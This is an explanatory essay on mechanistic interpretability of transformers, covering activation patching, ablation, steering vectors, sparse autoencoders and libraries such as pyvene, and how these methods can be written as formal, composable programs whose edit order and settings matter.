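# Writing Interpretability Methods as Formal, Composable Programs

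## What does a verbal description of an interpretability method leave out?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the network's intermediate values, alter some of them, and see how the output changes. They mostly publish the result as prose, with code written for that one study. Several groups have instead tried to write the methods as explicit programs, built from parts that a machine can check, store, recombine and rerun. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much the prose leaves out.

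### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 and the field's favourite specimen, uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to them. The running total is the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

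$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part moves information between token positions. It consists of several *heads* working side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head $r$ multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. Comparing queries with keys gives an attention pattern $A^r$, a table of how much each position draws on every other, and the head then adds

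$$\Delta h^r = W_O^r\, V^r (A^r)^\top$$

to the residual stream. Here $V^r (A^r)^\top$ is the mixture of values that the head has gathered (64 numbers per position in GPT-2 small), and the *output projection* $W_O^r$ expands it to 768. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately: it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer an *unembedding* matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

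The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are *weights*, which are fixed by training and are the same for every input. $h$, $V$, $A$ and $\Delta h$ are *activations*, which the network computes on each run. A *log* is the stored record of a run: its inputs, outputs, settings, and whichever activations were saved. For one 15-token prompt, the residual stream after each layer alone takes up 12 × 15 × 768 = 138,240 numbers, so logs tend to include only some activations. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask researchers to log the altered internal states as well as the final scores, because those states determine which explanations an experiment could have distinguished.

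### The methods

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on saved activations to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, though the network may not use it. The *logit lens* also reads activations without changing them. It applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding directly to the residual stream from a middle layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.

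*Activation patching* changes a model's activations during a run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt twice, first unchanged and then with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the replacement shifts the answer towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

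*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The crude way is to set its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's average output as a constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. A third option is to substitute the component's output on another input, which makes ablation the same operation as patching.

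A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) computed one for LLaMA-2-13B in *MURANO*, the paper that presents the Murano software library. They took the model's mean activation on true statements and subtracted its mean activation on false ones. Adding this vector to the activations on false statements covered 88% of the gap between the model's scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE".

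A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder $E$ produces coefficients $z = E(h)$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term keeps most coefficients at zero. The hope is that each dictionary entry, or *feature*, stands for one recognisable concept, which single neurons often do not.

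A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's components that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. Unlike the others, it is a finding rather than a procedure. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### "We patched head 9 of layer 9 on the indirect object task"

An interpretability researcher would understand this sentence at once. The task comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like this one: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Each prompt has the form

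$$x = T(\mathrm{IO}, \mathrm{S}, \text{place}, \text{item}), \qquad y(x) = \mathrm{IO},$$

where $T$ is one of 15 sentence templates, IO is the name that occurs once, S is the subject's name, which occurs twice (at positions S1 and S2), and $y(x)$ is the correct next token, which the model must predict from the last position, END. The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*:

$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{IO}}(x) - \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{S}}(x).$$

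Patching experiments normally rescale it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the score

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

in which "clean" means the original prompt and "corrupted" the altered one. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the behaviour fully, and 0 that it did nothing.

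Even the address of the head needs a convention. The count starts at zero, so "head 9 of layer 9" (also 9.9 or L9H9) is the tenth head of the tenth layer. That one is easy to settle. The rest of the sentence fits at least three published experiments:

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that receives the patch | original prompt | corrupted prompt | original prompt |
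| Source of the replacement | same template, three random names | original prompt | corrupted prompt |
| Token position | END | all positions | final token |
| Other attention heads | held fixed | recompute | held fixed |
| MLPs | recompute | recompute | recompute |
| Score | change in mean logit difference | rescaled logit difference, among others | percentage change in mean logit difference |

When the replacement activation comes from a second input, a patch can only reveal what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several choices of second input for this task. Making Mary the giver, with both names left in place, traces the value and position of the indirect object. Putting a third name at S2 breaks the task, and so traces whatever responds to a name occurring twice. The replacement can also come from a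 different network. *Weight Patching* (2026) inserts activations from a specialised model into its base model while both process the same prompt.

The direction of patching can also change the result. Suppose an output needs both component A and component B. Copying a clean A into a corrupted run changes nothing, because B is still corrupted, but copying a corrupted A into a clean run breaks the behaviour. *PatchLens* tells its non-expert readers that an unchanged answer means the information was elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case because A is as necessary as B.

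It usually doesn't matter if a description omits whether a head's output is patched before or after the output projection. The projection is a fixed linear map, so replacing the head's whole output with its value from another input has the same effect on either side of it. The saved tensors do differ, with 64 numbers per position before the projection and 768 after, so a script written for one will fail on the other. The choice affects results when the patch adds noise of a set size, replaces only some coordinates, or comes from another model with its own projection matrix.

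The sentence also leaves out which components stay frozen, a more serious omission. Two more layers follow layer 9, so 24 later heads and three MLPs receive the changed residual stream. If they recompute, the patch measures the head's total effect. If the experimenter holds the later heads at their old values, it measures something closer to the head's direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect with a technique called path patching, and found that 9.9 and two other heads, which they called the Name Movers, push the answer strongly towards the right name. Yet when they ablated all three at once and let everything else recompute, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern. The three heads had the strongest negative effects when patched one at a time with the other heads held fixed,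 but mean-ablating all three raised the logit difference slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Head 9.9 can therefore appear either central to the task or nearly dispensable, depending on whether the later components recompute.

Nor does one patch reveal whether a head's effect would survive a change elsewhere. Write $Y(u,v)$ for the logit difference with an earlier head forced to output $u$ and a Name Mover forced to output $v$, and let 0 stand for the unaltered output. While the earlier head outputs $u$, the Name Mover's effect is $E_v(u) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)$. Kadu and colleagues measure how far that effect moves when the earlier head changes:

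$$T_C = E_v(u) - E_v(0),$$

which is zero when the Name Mover's effect carries over. Patching one head at a time generally supplies neither of the two readings that make up $E_v(u)$. In GPT-2 small the discrepancy turned out small, at a median of 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, though single states were further off. It took extra runs to find out.

The choice of metric can change how well even the unpatched model appears to perform. Wang and colleagues report a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at about 80%, apparently because it requires the model to predict the right token outright, not just to prefer it to the other name. Rescaling can also change how large a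 patch's effect appears. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives a mean logit difference of 3.55 for the clean model and −3.55 with corrupted activations in every head. A patched run with a logit difference of 0 scores 0.5 under the formula above, which suggests a halfway result. Expressed as a percentage change from the clean value, as Bayat Makou and colleagues report their results, the same run scores −100%.

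Finally, a verbal description can leave out how the scores are averaged across prompts. For example, if a patch cuts the logit difference from 6 to 3 on one prompt and raises it from 0.5 to 1 on another, dividing the average patched value by the average clean value gives 62%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 125%. On real data, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and substantially higher averages when the percentages were calculated first.

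A good methods section would specify most of these details, and carefully written papers do, but nothing requires a paper to include them.

### What was done, and what the model computes

Written as a program, the experiment of Wang and colleagues on head 9.9 looks roughly like this:

```
clean   = run(model, prompt)
other   = run(model, prompt_with_three_random_names)
patched = run(model, prompt,
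              set  = {L9H9 at END: other[L9H9 at END]},
              hold = {all other heads: clean})
effect  = mean(LD(patched)) - mean(LD(clean))
```

The same paper contains a second program, of a quite different kind. It is the algorithm that GPT-2 small supposedly carries out:

```
names = all names in the sentence
return the names that occur exactly once
```

The experiment program records the *method* in terms of heads and positions, with no term for a duplicate name. The algorithm is the *explanation*, and it is written without reference to heads. Connecting them takes further claims about which components do which step, such as the claim that the Name Movers carry out the return step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) draws a related distinction, dividing reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts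 do, and testing the description.

It is easy to formalise either the method or the explanation and believe one has formalised both. The method program is correct if it matches what the experimenter ran, so it can be correct and reproduce the results exactly while the explanation is false. The explanation must also hold for inputs that nobody has patched. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary a second time. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm they proposed returns nothing. GPT-2 small did get worse. Its mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. But it still preferred the right name in more than three cases out of four, which the algorithm cannot explain. The explanation is therefore partly right, and describing the patching more precisely would not have revealed the gap.

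### Types, composition, syntax and semantics

All the attempts at formalisation use four terms from programming, including *type* and *composition*. The expression `count(words(text))` counts the words in a text. The function `words` takes a text and returns a list, and `count` takes a list and returns a number. Text, list and number are *types*. *Composition* is feeding the output of one function to the next, which works here because `words` returns the type that `count` accepts. A type checker can reject `words(count(text))`, where the types don't match, before anything runs.

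*Syntax* covers the names and how they fit together, while *semantics* is what the functions do. Suppose one programmer's `words` function splits "ice-cream" in two and another's does not. Their programs have the same syntax and types but produce different counts.

In GPT-2 small, an attention head's output after projection and an MLP's output are both lists of 768 numbers per position, so a check on size alone would let someone patch one into the other by mistake. A type that also specifies the site would catch this error. It would not catch a badly chosen corrupted prompt, because good and bad choices of prompt have the same type.

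### Three promises

People who want interpretability methods written as formal programs promise, first, verification. A machine could check an experiment for mistakes before it runs, and might eventually check claims about what a network computes.

Writing a method as a formal program should also make it *reproducible*, since another group could rerun the stored program and get the same numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads a study's report and also runs its code. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures were minor, such as missing packages and mismatched array sizes. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 where the rerun gave 0.72, because the original had used only a subset of the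 examples. With full access, the evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Without the code, or without permission to run it, agreement dropped to about 45% on average.

Formal programs could also make methods easier to compare. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices, including the kind of component, the replacement value and the token positions, plus the choice of metric. They compared seven published studies on these choices and found that no two had the same combination. If the experiments were written as programs in a common form, anyone could find such differences by comparing files instead of reconstructing them from seven methods sections.

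## Which operations do the methods share, and when do they compose?

Researchers need a common set of operations for writing experiments as files that they can compare. The idea is older than most work on language models. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which studied the image classifier GoogLeNet, treated interpretability methods as parts that combine under a "unified grammar". In this grammar, each element of a display shows some content, such as activations, on a substrate, which is a way of dividing a layer into neurons, positions or groups. Operations filter the content or project it onto another substrate. But the grammar was designed for displays, and the article's example operations rearrange what the network has already computed, whereas patching, ablation and steering change an activation and let the network continue running.

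### A small vocabulary

Eight operations are enough to write the common methods. The set below is an illustration and belongs to no particular software library.

| Operation | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `run` | a model, a prompt, a list of edits (which may be empty) | a log |
| `read` | a log, a site | an activation |
| `write` | a site, a function from activations to activations | an edit |
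| `edit_weights` | a model, a function from weights to weights | a model |
| `fit` | a list of activations, with labels if the method needs them | a map |
| `project` | a map, a vector | a vector |
| `aggregate` | a rule such as the mean, a list of values of one type | one value of that type |
| `score` | a log | a number |

A *map* is any function from vectors to vectors, such as the unembedding or the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. `write` returns an edit and doesn't change the log, because the layers after the site must be recomputed, and only `run` can do that. Holding a head at its old value, as in path patching, is also a `write`.

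The logit lens only reads:

```
h      = read(run(M, prompt, []), residual stream after layer 6 at END)
logits = project(unembed, project(final_norm, h))
```

Steering with a difference of means reads many runs and then writes to one. With `s` as the site:

```
plus    = aggregate(mean, [read(run(M, p, []), s) for p in positives])
minus   = aggregate(mean, [read(run(M, p, []), s) for p in negatives])
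v       = plus - minus
steered = run(M, prompt, [write(s, h -> h + alpha * v)])
```

Activation patching needs no average, only one activation from another run:

```
a       = read(run(M, source, []), s)
patched = run(M, destination, [write(s, h -> a)])
effect  = score(patched) - score(run(M, destination, []))
```

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) steers with a sparse autoencoder by fixing one feature $f$ at a chosen value $\alpha$, following an earlier method. The encoder `E` and decoder `D` come from a previous `fit`.

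```
clamp(h):
    z  = project(E, h)
    e  = h - project(D, z)
    z2 = z with entry f set to alpha
    return project(D, z2) + e

steered = run(M, prompt, [write(s, clamp)])
```

The term `e` is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and adding it back stops that part of the activation from disappearing. The decoder is linear apart from a constant, so everything except feature $f$ cancels:

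$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f ,$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction in the decoder. This looks much more like ordinary steering than the code suggests. The difference is that a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, while the clamp adds more when the feature is weak and less when it is already strong. Patching is the odd one out, since it throws the old activation away.

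Writing the methods this way also shows that one direction can be used for both reading and writing. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, used the difference of means both as a detector (take its dot product with each token's activation and keep the largest) and as a steering vector. Methods of this kind were best at detecting concepts, but prompting the model beat all of them at steering. A direction that reads a concept well may therefore be a poor one to write with, even though both uses are well typed.

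The programs also don't specify which feature to clamp or how strongly, and steering performance depends a good deal on both choices. Wu and colleagues found sparse autoencoders uncompetitive at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned $\alpha$ for each feature separately. Their results came close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

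### What shape types catch

A steering vector computed on GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so it can't be added to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 per token. If an activation's type includes its width, a checker can reject the addition `h + alpha * v` before anyone loads a model. PyTorch, which most of this code uses, would also raise an error, but only when the run reached that line.

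Checking only the width is a weak test, as the mix-up of attention and MLP outputs in the previous section showed. It also misses a more likely mistake, using a direction at the wrong layer of the right model. Wu and colleagues worked at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Directions for both layers have 2,304 numbers, so swapping them raises no error. But the documentation of *Tuned Lens*, a software package for reading middle layers, warns that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". A direction that means one thing at layer 10 may therefore mean something else, or nothing, at layer 20.

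How much damage this does depends on the model. In *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still produce the same outputs, in which case the logit lens would return nonsense. GPT-2 evidently doesn't do this, perhaps because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It still returned a well-formed probability distribution each time, so a shape check would not have caught the failure.

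Putting the layer into the type would catch the swapped directions, but it would also reject the logit lens, which deliberately applies a final-layer map to a middle-layer activation. One solution is to require an explicit conversion between layers. The logit lens would use the identity function, on the assumption that the two layers share coordinates. The tuned lens would use an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) trained for each layer. Type checking can't determine which conversion is right, but anyone reading the program can see that it contains one.

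### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) makes this conversion a separate parameter, the mapping $f$. A Patchscope takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. Its source consists of a prompt $S$, a token position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. Its target consists of a prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, the mapping $f$, a model $M^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$.

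```
h   = read(run(M, S, []), layer l at position i)
out = run(M*, T, [write(layer l* at position i*, old -> project(f, h))])
```

The mapping has the type $f: \mathbb{R}^{d} \to \mathbb{R}^{d^*}$, where $d$ and $d^*$ are the widths of the two models. Moving an activation from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model to the 13-billion-parameter one means turning 4,096 numbers into 5,120, so $f$ can't be the identity there, and the researchers had to train it.

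The logit lens is the special case in which both runs use the same model, $f$ is the identity, and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. Only the final rescaling and the unembedding follow that layer, and they treat each position separately, so the target prompt makes no difference.

In *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching used to look for where a model stores facts, the target prompt is the source prompt with random noise added, $f$ is again the identity, and $\ell^* = \ell$. The experimenter restores one clean activation in the noisy run and checks whether the model gives the right answer again. A linear probe does not fit the scheme because it consists of a `fit` and a `project`, with no second run to insert anything into. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mark it as not applicable.

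Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the list of settings because it connects methods that seem unrelated and shows which combinations nobody has tried, not as a contribution in itself. Most earlier methods, for instance, used the same prompt for both runs. The target prompt can instead give a few examples of repeated tokens, as in "cat → cat; 7 → 7; x", which encourages the model to name whatever activation replaces the x. On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this predicted the model's eventual next token better than the logit lens or a tuned lens from layer 10 upwards. Another new setting inserts an activation, such as the one for a country, into a prompt like "The largest city in x". Without any training, it clearly beat a trained probe on six of twelve such tasks and clearly lost on one.

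The layers after the patch keep computing, so these results need careful interpretation. If the model answers "Paris" after receiving an activation for France, the activation may have contained the capital, or the later layers may have retrieved it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that the model can get from the activation to the answer.

The nine settings also do not specify a score or which components the experimenter holds fixed. In the previous section, two of the experiments on head 9.9 froze the other heads and one let them recompute. A Patchscope description would not record this difference, because it describes only what goes in and where.

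### Tensor product representations

Patchscopes describes what the methods share in terms of what the experimenter does. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) instead proposes a shared structure in the activations that would explain why several different methods all work.

Take the sequence 2, 1, 7. If a network simply added up one vector per number, it could not tell this sequence from 2, 7, 1. A *tensor product representation* gets round this by binding each *filler* (the number) to a *role* (its position):

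$$f_2 \otimes r_{1\text{st}} + f_1 \otimes r_{2\text{nd}} + f_7 \otimes r_{3\text{rd}} .$$

Zhang and McCoy suppose that an activation is computed from a sum of products $f \otimes r$, each pairing a filler vector $f$ with a role vector $r$. For sentences, the fillers are words and the roles are subject, verb and object. The product $f \otimes r$ is the table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. To give the activation, the sum of these tables is flattened into a single vector, multiplied by a matrix $W$ and shifted by a constant $b$.

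To find the filler in role $j$, we multiply the table by a vector $u_j$ chosen so that $r_j \cdot u_j = 1$ and $r_i \cdot u_j = 0$ for every other role. This removes every term except $f_j$, which we compare with the known fillers to give each one a score. Undoing $W$, extracting $f_j$ and comparing are all linear steps, so they combine into a single matrix, which is a linear probe. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder can be derived in much the same way, with one feature for each pairing of filler and role.

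Patching follows by subtraction. If two prompts differ only in their subject, everything else cancels:

$$h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{destination}} = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ is the flattening. The same cancellation explains why word vectors support analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. It also means that a single `fit` could replace the separate training of every probe and autoencoder, and could supply the difference between two activations without running the model on both prompts.

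Zhang and McCoy tried this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula captured over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models. Probes they built from the formula largely matched trained probes. In a separate test on digit sequences, the two kinds of probe also did badly at the same positions. Their autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly less well than trained ones, with an average $R^2$ of 0.96. In the patching experiment, the models had to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an earlier active one. The effects of constructed and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher.

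That last correlation is less surprising given how the experiment was set up. The constructed patch starts from a real activation and changes only the part that depends on the subject, so it can succeed even if the formula describes the rest of the activation poorly. The correlation also covers every layer and token position, including those where neither patch has any effect. The researchers chose the fillers and roles by hand for sentences with one rigid structure. Within that structure, the agreement is good evidence that the four methods pick up the same thing. Ordinary text is much harder because nobody knows the roles in advance.

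### When order matters

When a program makes several edits, their order may matter. The table shows four pairs of edits. In the last three, both edits apply to the same activation $h$.

| First edit | Second edit | Result | Result in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| set head 9.9 to 0 | set head 10.0 to its mean | both heads set | the same |
| add $v$ | add $w$ | $h + v + w$ | the same |
| set to 0 | set to the mean $m$ | $m$ | 0 |
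| add $v$ | set to 0 | 0 | $v$ |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives general rules for combining interventions. A *hard intervention* sets a variable to a fixed value regardless of what the model would have computed. Here $x \circ y$ means doing $x$ and then $y$. Hard interventions on different variables commute, so $x \circ y = y \circ x$. When two hard interventions set the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier, so $x \circ y = y$. Geiger and colleagues call any set of edits that combine in this way an *intervention algebra*.

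The two rules give a simple method for comparing programs written as lists of hard interventions. In each list, we delete every edit that a later edit to the same variable overrides, then sort the rest by variable. Two lists do the same thing to every model exactly when the resulting lists are identical, which a computer can check without running the models.

Activation patching qualifies if every replacement value comes from a separate run that finished beforehand. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the experimenter instead takes the second replacement value from a run that already contains the first patch, the order can matter.

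Steering does not qualify, because its result depends on the activation's previous value. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an edit that flips a variable between 0 and 1. Flipping twice restores the original value, but the second rule requires that doing the same edit twice equal doing it once. Steering breaks this rule too, because adding $v$ twice adds $2v$ in total. Additions to the same activation do commute with one another.

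Two edits to the same variable can still commute if they change different parts of it. For example, replacing the first digit of a number and replacing its last digit give the same result in either order. Setting an activation's coordinates along two perpendicular directions also commutes. Geiger and colleagues use this to treat features that spread over many neurons as if they were separate variables.

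The features of a sparse autoencoder generally aren't separate in this sense, because the dictionary has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Suppose features $f$ and $g$ both have the value 2, and adding one unit of either feature's direction, $d_f$ or $d_g$, raises the encoder's reading of that feature by 1 and of the other by 0.5. Clamping $f$ to 10 adds $8d_f$, which raises $g$ to 6, so clamping $g$ to 10 afterwards adds only $4d_g$, for a total change of $8d_f + 4d_g$. The opposite order changes the activation by $4d_f + 8d_g$, and clamping both in one step changes it by $8d_f + 8d_g$. The description "we clamped features $f$ and $g$ to 10" could therefore refer to any of these three interventions.

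Edits that commute can still interact. The three Name Mover heads from the previous section are separate variables, so mean-ablating them gives the same result in any order. But their joint effect need not equal the sum of their individual effects, and in GPT-2 small it was far from that sum.

### A "complete" calculus for single edits

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, set out what they call a complete intervention calculus. It covers activation patching, path patching, mean ablation and attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patches from gradients. They treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time and describe the activation $x_\ell$ at one token position by a list of $N$ functions of it, $\Psi(x_\ell)$. With the right functions, each layer acts on this list linearly:

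$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) = A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell ,$$

where $u_\ell$ is what attention adds at layer $\ell$. A patch that changes the list by $\delta$ at layer $\ell_0$ then changes it by $A^{\ell-\ell_0}\delta$ at a later layer $\ell$. Each eigenvector of $A$ carries its share of the change forward independently of the others.

"Complete" has a technical meaning here. The permitted operations must be closed under composition and linear combination, they must be able to produce every possible change $\delta$, and applying one before a layer must equal applying it after. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

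- Passing any of the $N$ functions through a layer gives a combination of the same $N$ functions.
- None of the functions is a combination of the others.
- What attention adds is uncorrelated with the current state $\Psi(x_\ell)$.
- The eigenvalues of $A$ are all different.

Estimating $A$ from data requires a further one, that the attention input varies in every direction.

Dhor and Chen describe the first of these as approximately true for the functions they use. For the third, they measured the correlation between state and attention input. The strongest correlation was 0.82 in GPT-2 small, 0.96 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.95 in Qwen3-8B-Base, though most of the variation in the attention input was unrelated to the state. Removing the correlated part shifted the eigenvalues by at least five times the sampling error. The formula for $\delta$ also uses the same matrix at every layer, and a single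 pooled matrix predicted the step from one layer to the next 16% to 39% worse than separate matrices did.

Treating $u_\ell$ as an outside input causes another problem. A patch then changes $x_\ell$ but not $u_\ell$, which amounts to freezing the later attention heads at their old outputs, the choice that mattered so much for head 9.9.

The theorem covers one additive change at a time, so it is of little use for questions about composition. Dhor and Chen leave composed changes and repeated patching for later, and they have not compared the theorem's predictions with measured patching effects.

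### Editing, compressing and unlearning

When edits change the weights, there is no short list of rules to fall back on, and researchers have to measure what order does. `edit_weights` takes a model and returns a model, so any sequence of such edits passes a type check. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations, mainly on Meta's Llama-3 8B. They drew on three families of methods:

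- *Knowledge editing* changes the model's answers to particular questions. They used ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and MEMIT, a dedicated fact editor.
- *Compression* makes the model cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT set some weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ store weights with fewer bits.
- *Unlearning* removes hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on the relevant topics.

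Each pair ran in both orders. *Order-free error* is 1 minus the score in the better order, and *order sensitivity* is the gap between the two orders. (The printed formula for order-free error takes the worse order, but the accompanying text describes the better one, and only that reading fits the reported numbers. Formal notation can contain slips too.) Together the two measures give the success of the knowledge edits in each order, where 1 is perfect:

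| Editing method | Combined with | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Wanda, 25% of weights removed | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning | gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the most extreme case, the edits work perfectly in one order and fail completely in the other. Gradient ascent damages the model so badly that Kolbeinsson and colleagues consider it unsuitable for combining with anything. But when the editor is fine-tuning, one of AWQ and GPTQ is far more sensitive to order than the other, even though they do the same job and have the same type.

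No single order was always best. Compressing before editing generally worked better with Wanda, SparseGPT and AWQ, while editing first worked better with GPTQ. Unlearning mostly worked better before compression. Most compression methods require the researcher to decompress the model before changing it, so to "compress, then edit", Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed the model, decompressed it, edited it and compressed it again. A type that distinguished compressed from uncompressed weights would have required the program to include the extra steps.

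A general test of ability would not have detected most of the effect of order. When MEMIT was combined with Wanda, changing the order changed the success of the edits by 0.24 but made almost no difference to the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

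## How is an experiment written as data that a machine can run?

The programs in the previous section are notation that a computer can't run directly. To carry one out, a researcher has to read or change a model's internal values while it computes. In PyTorch, the usual tool is a *hook*, a function attached to a module (PyTorch's word for a layer or part of one). PyTorch calls the hook whenever the module runs and passes it the module's input or output. If the hook changes those values, the rest of the network computes with the new ones.

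Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They set three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". With a hook, the central lines look like this:

```
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

def set_neurons(module, input):
    input[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

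hook = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
out  = lm(**inputs)
hook.remove()
```

`down_proj` is the last matrix of the MLP, so its input is the layer's list of neurons. The code works with only one implementation of one model, because the address in the first line is a path through Llama's source code and other models have different paths. If the researcher forgets the last line, every later run also includes the edit. `set_neurons` exists only in the memory of a running program, so there is no file that someone else could check or compare with their own.

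### pyvene: interventions as dictionaries

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, present a Python library in which an intervention is a dictionary, a list of named fields with values. Their first example sets three numbers in GPT-2 to zero:

| Field | Value | Meaning | Given in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `layer` | 0 | the first layer | configuration |
| `component` | `mlp_output` | which activation in that layer | configuration |
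| `intervention_type` | `VanillaIntervention` | replace the old value | configuration |
| `base` | "The capital of Spain is" | the prompt | call |
| `unit_locations` | 3 | the token position | call |
| `subspaces` | 10, 11, 12 | which of the 768 numbers | call |
| `source_representations` | zeros | the replacement | call |

Small changes to these fields give other methods. Replacing the zeros with activations from a second prompt turns the experiment into activation patching. `AdditionIntervention` adds to the old value, as in steering, and `CollectIntervention` records the value without changing it.

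The dictionary is also more reliable than the prose around it. Wu and colleagues describe position 3 as the "3rd token", but pyvene counts from zero, as another of their examples shows by using 3 for the fourth token. The edit therefore changes the activation at "Spain", not at "of".

When there are several interventions, a `mode` field records whether they run in parallel or in serial, which the previous section showed can matter. In parallel mode, all the replacement values go into a single run on the base prompt. In serial mode, pyvene patches the first source into the second source's run, then takes the second replacement value from that altered run.

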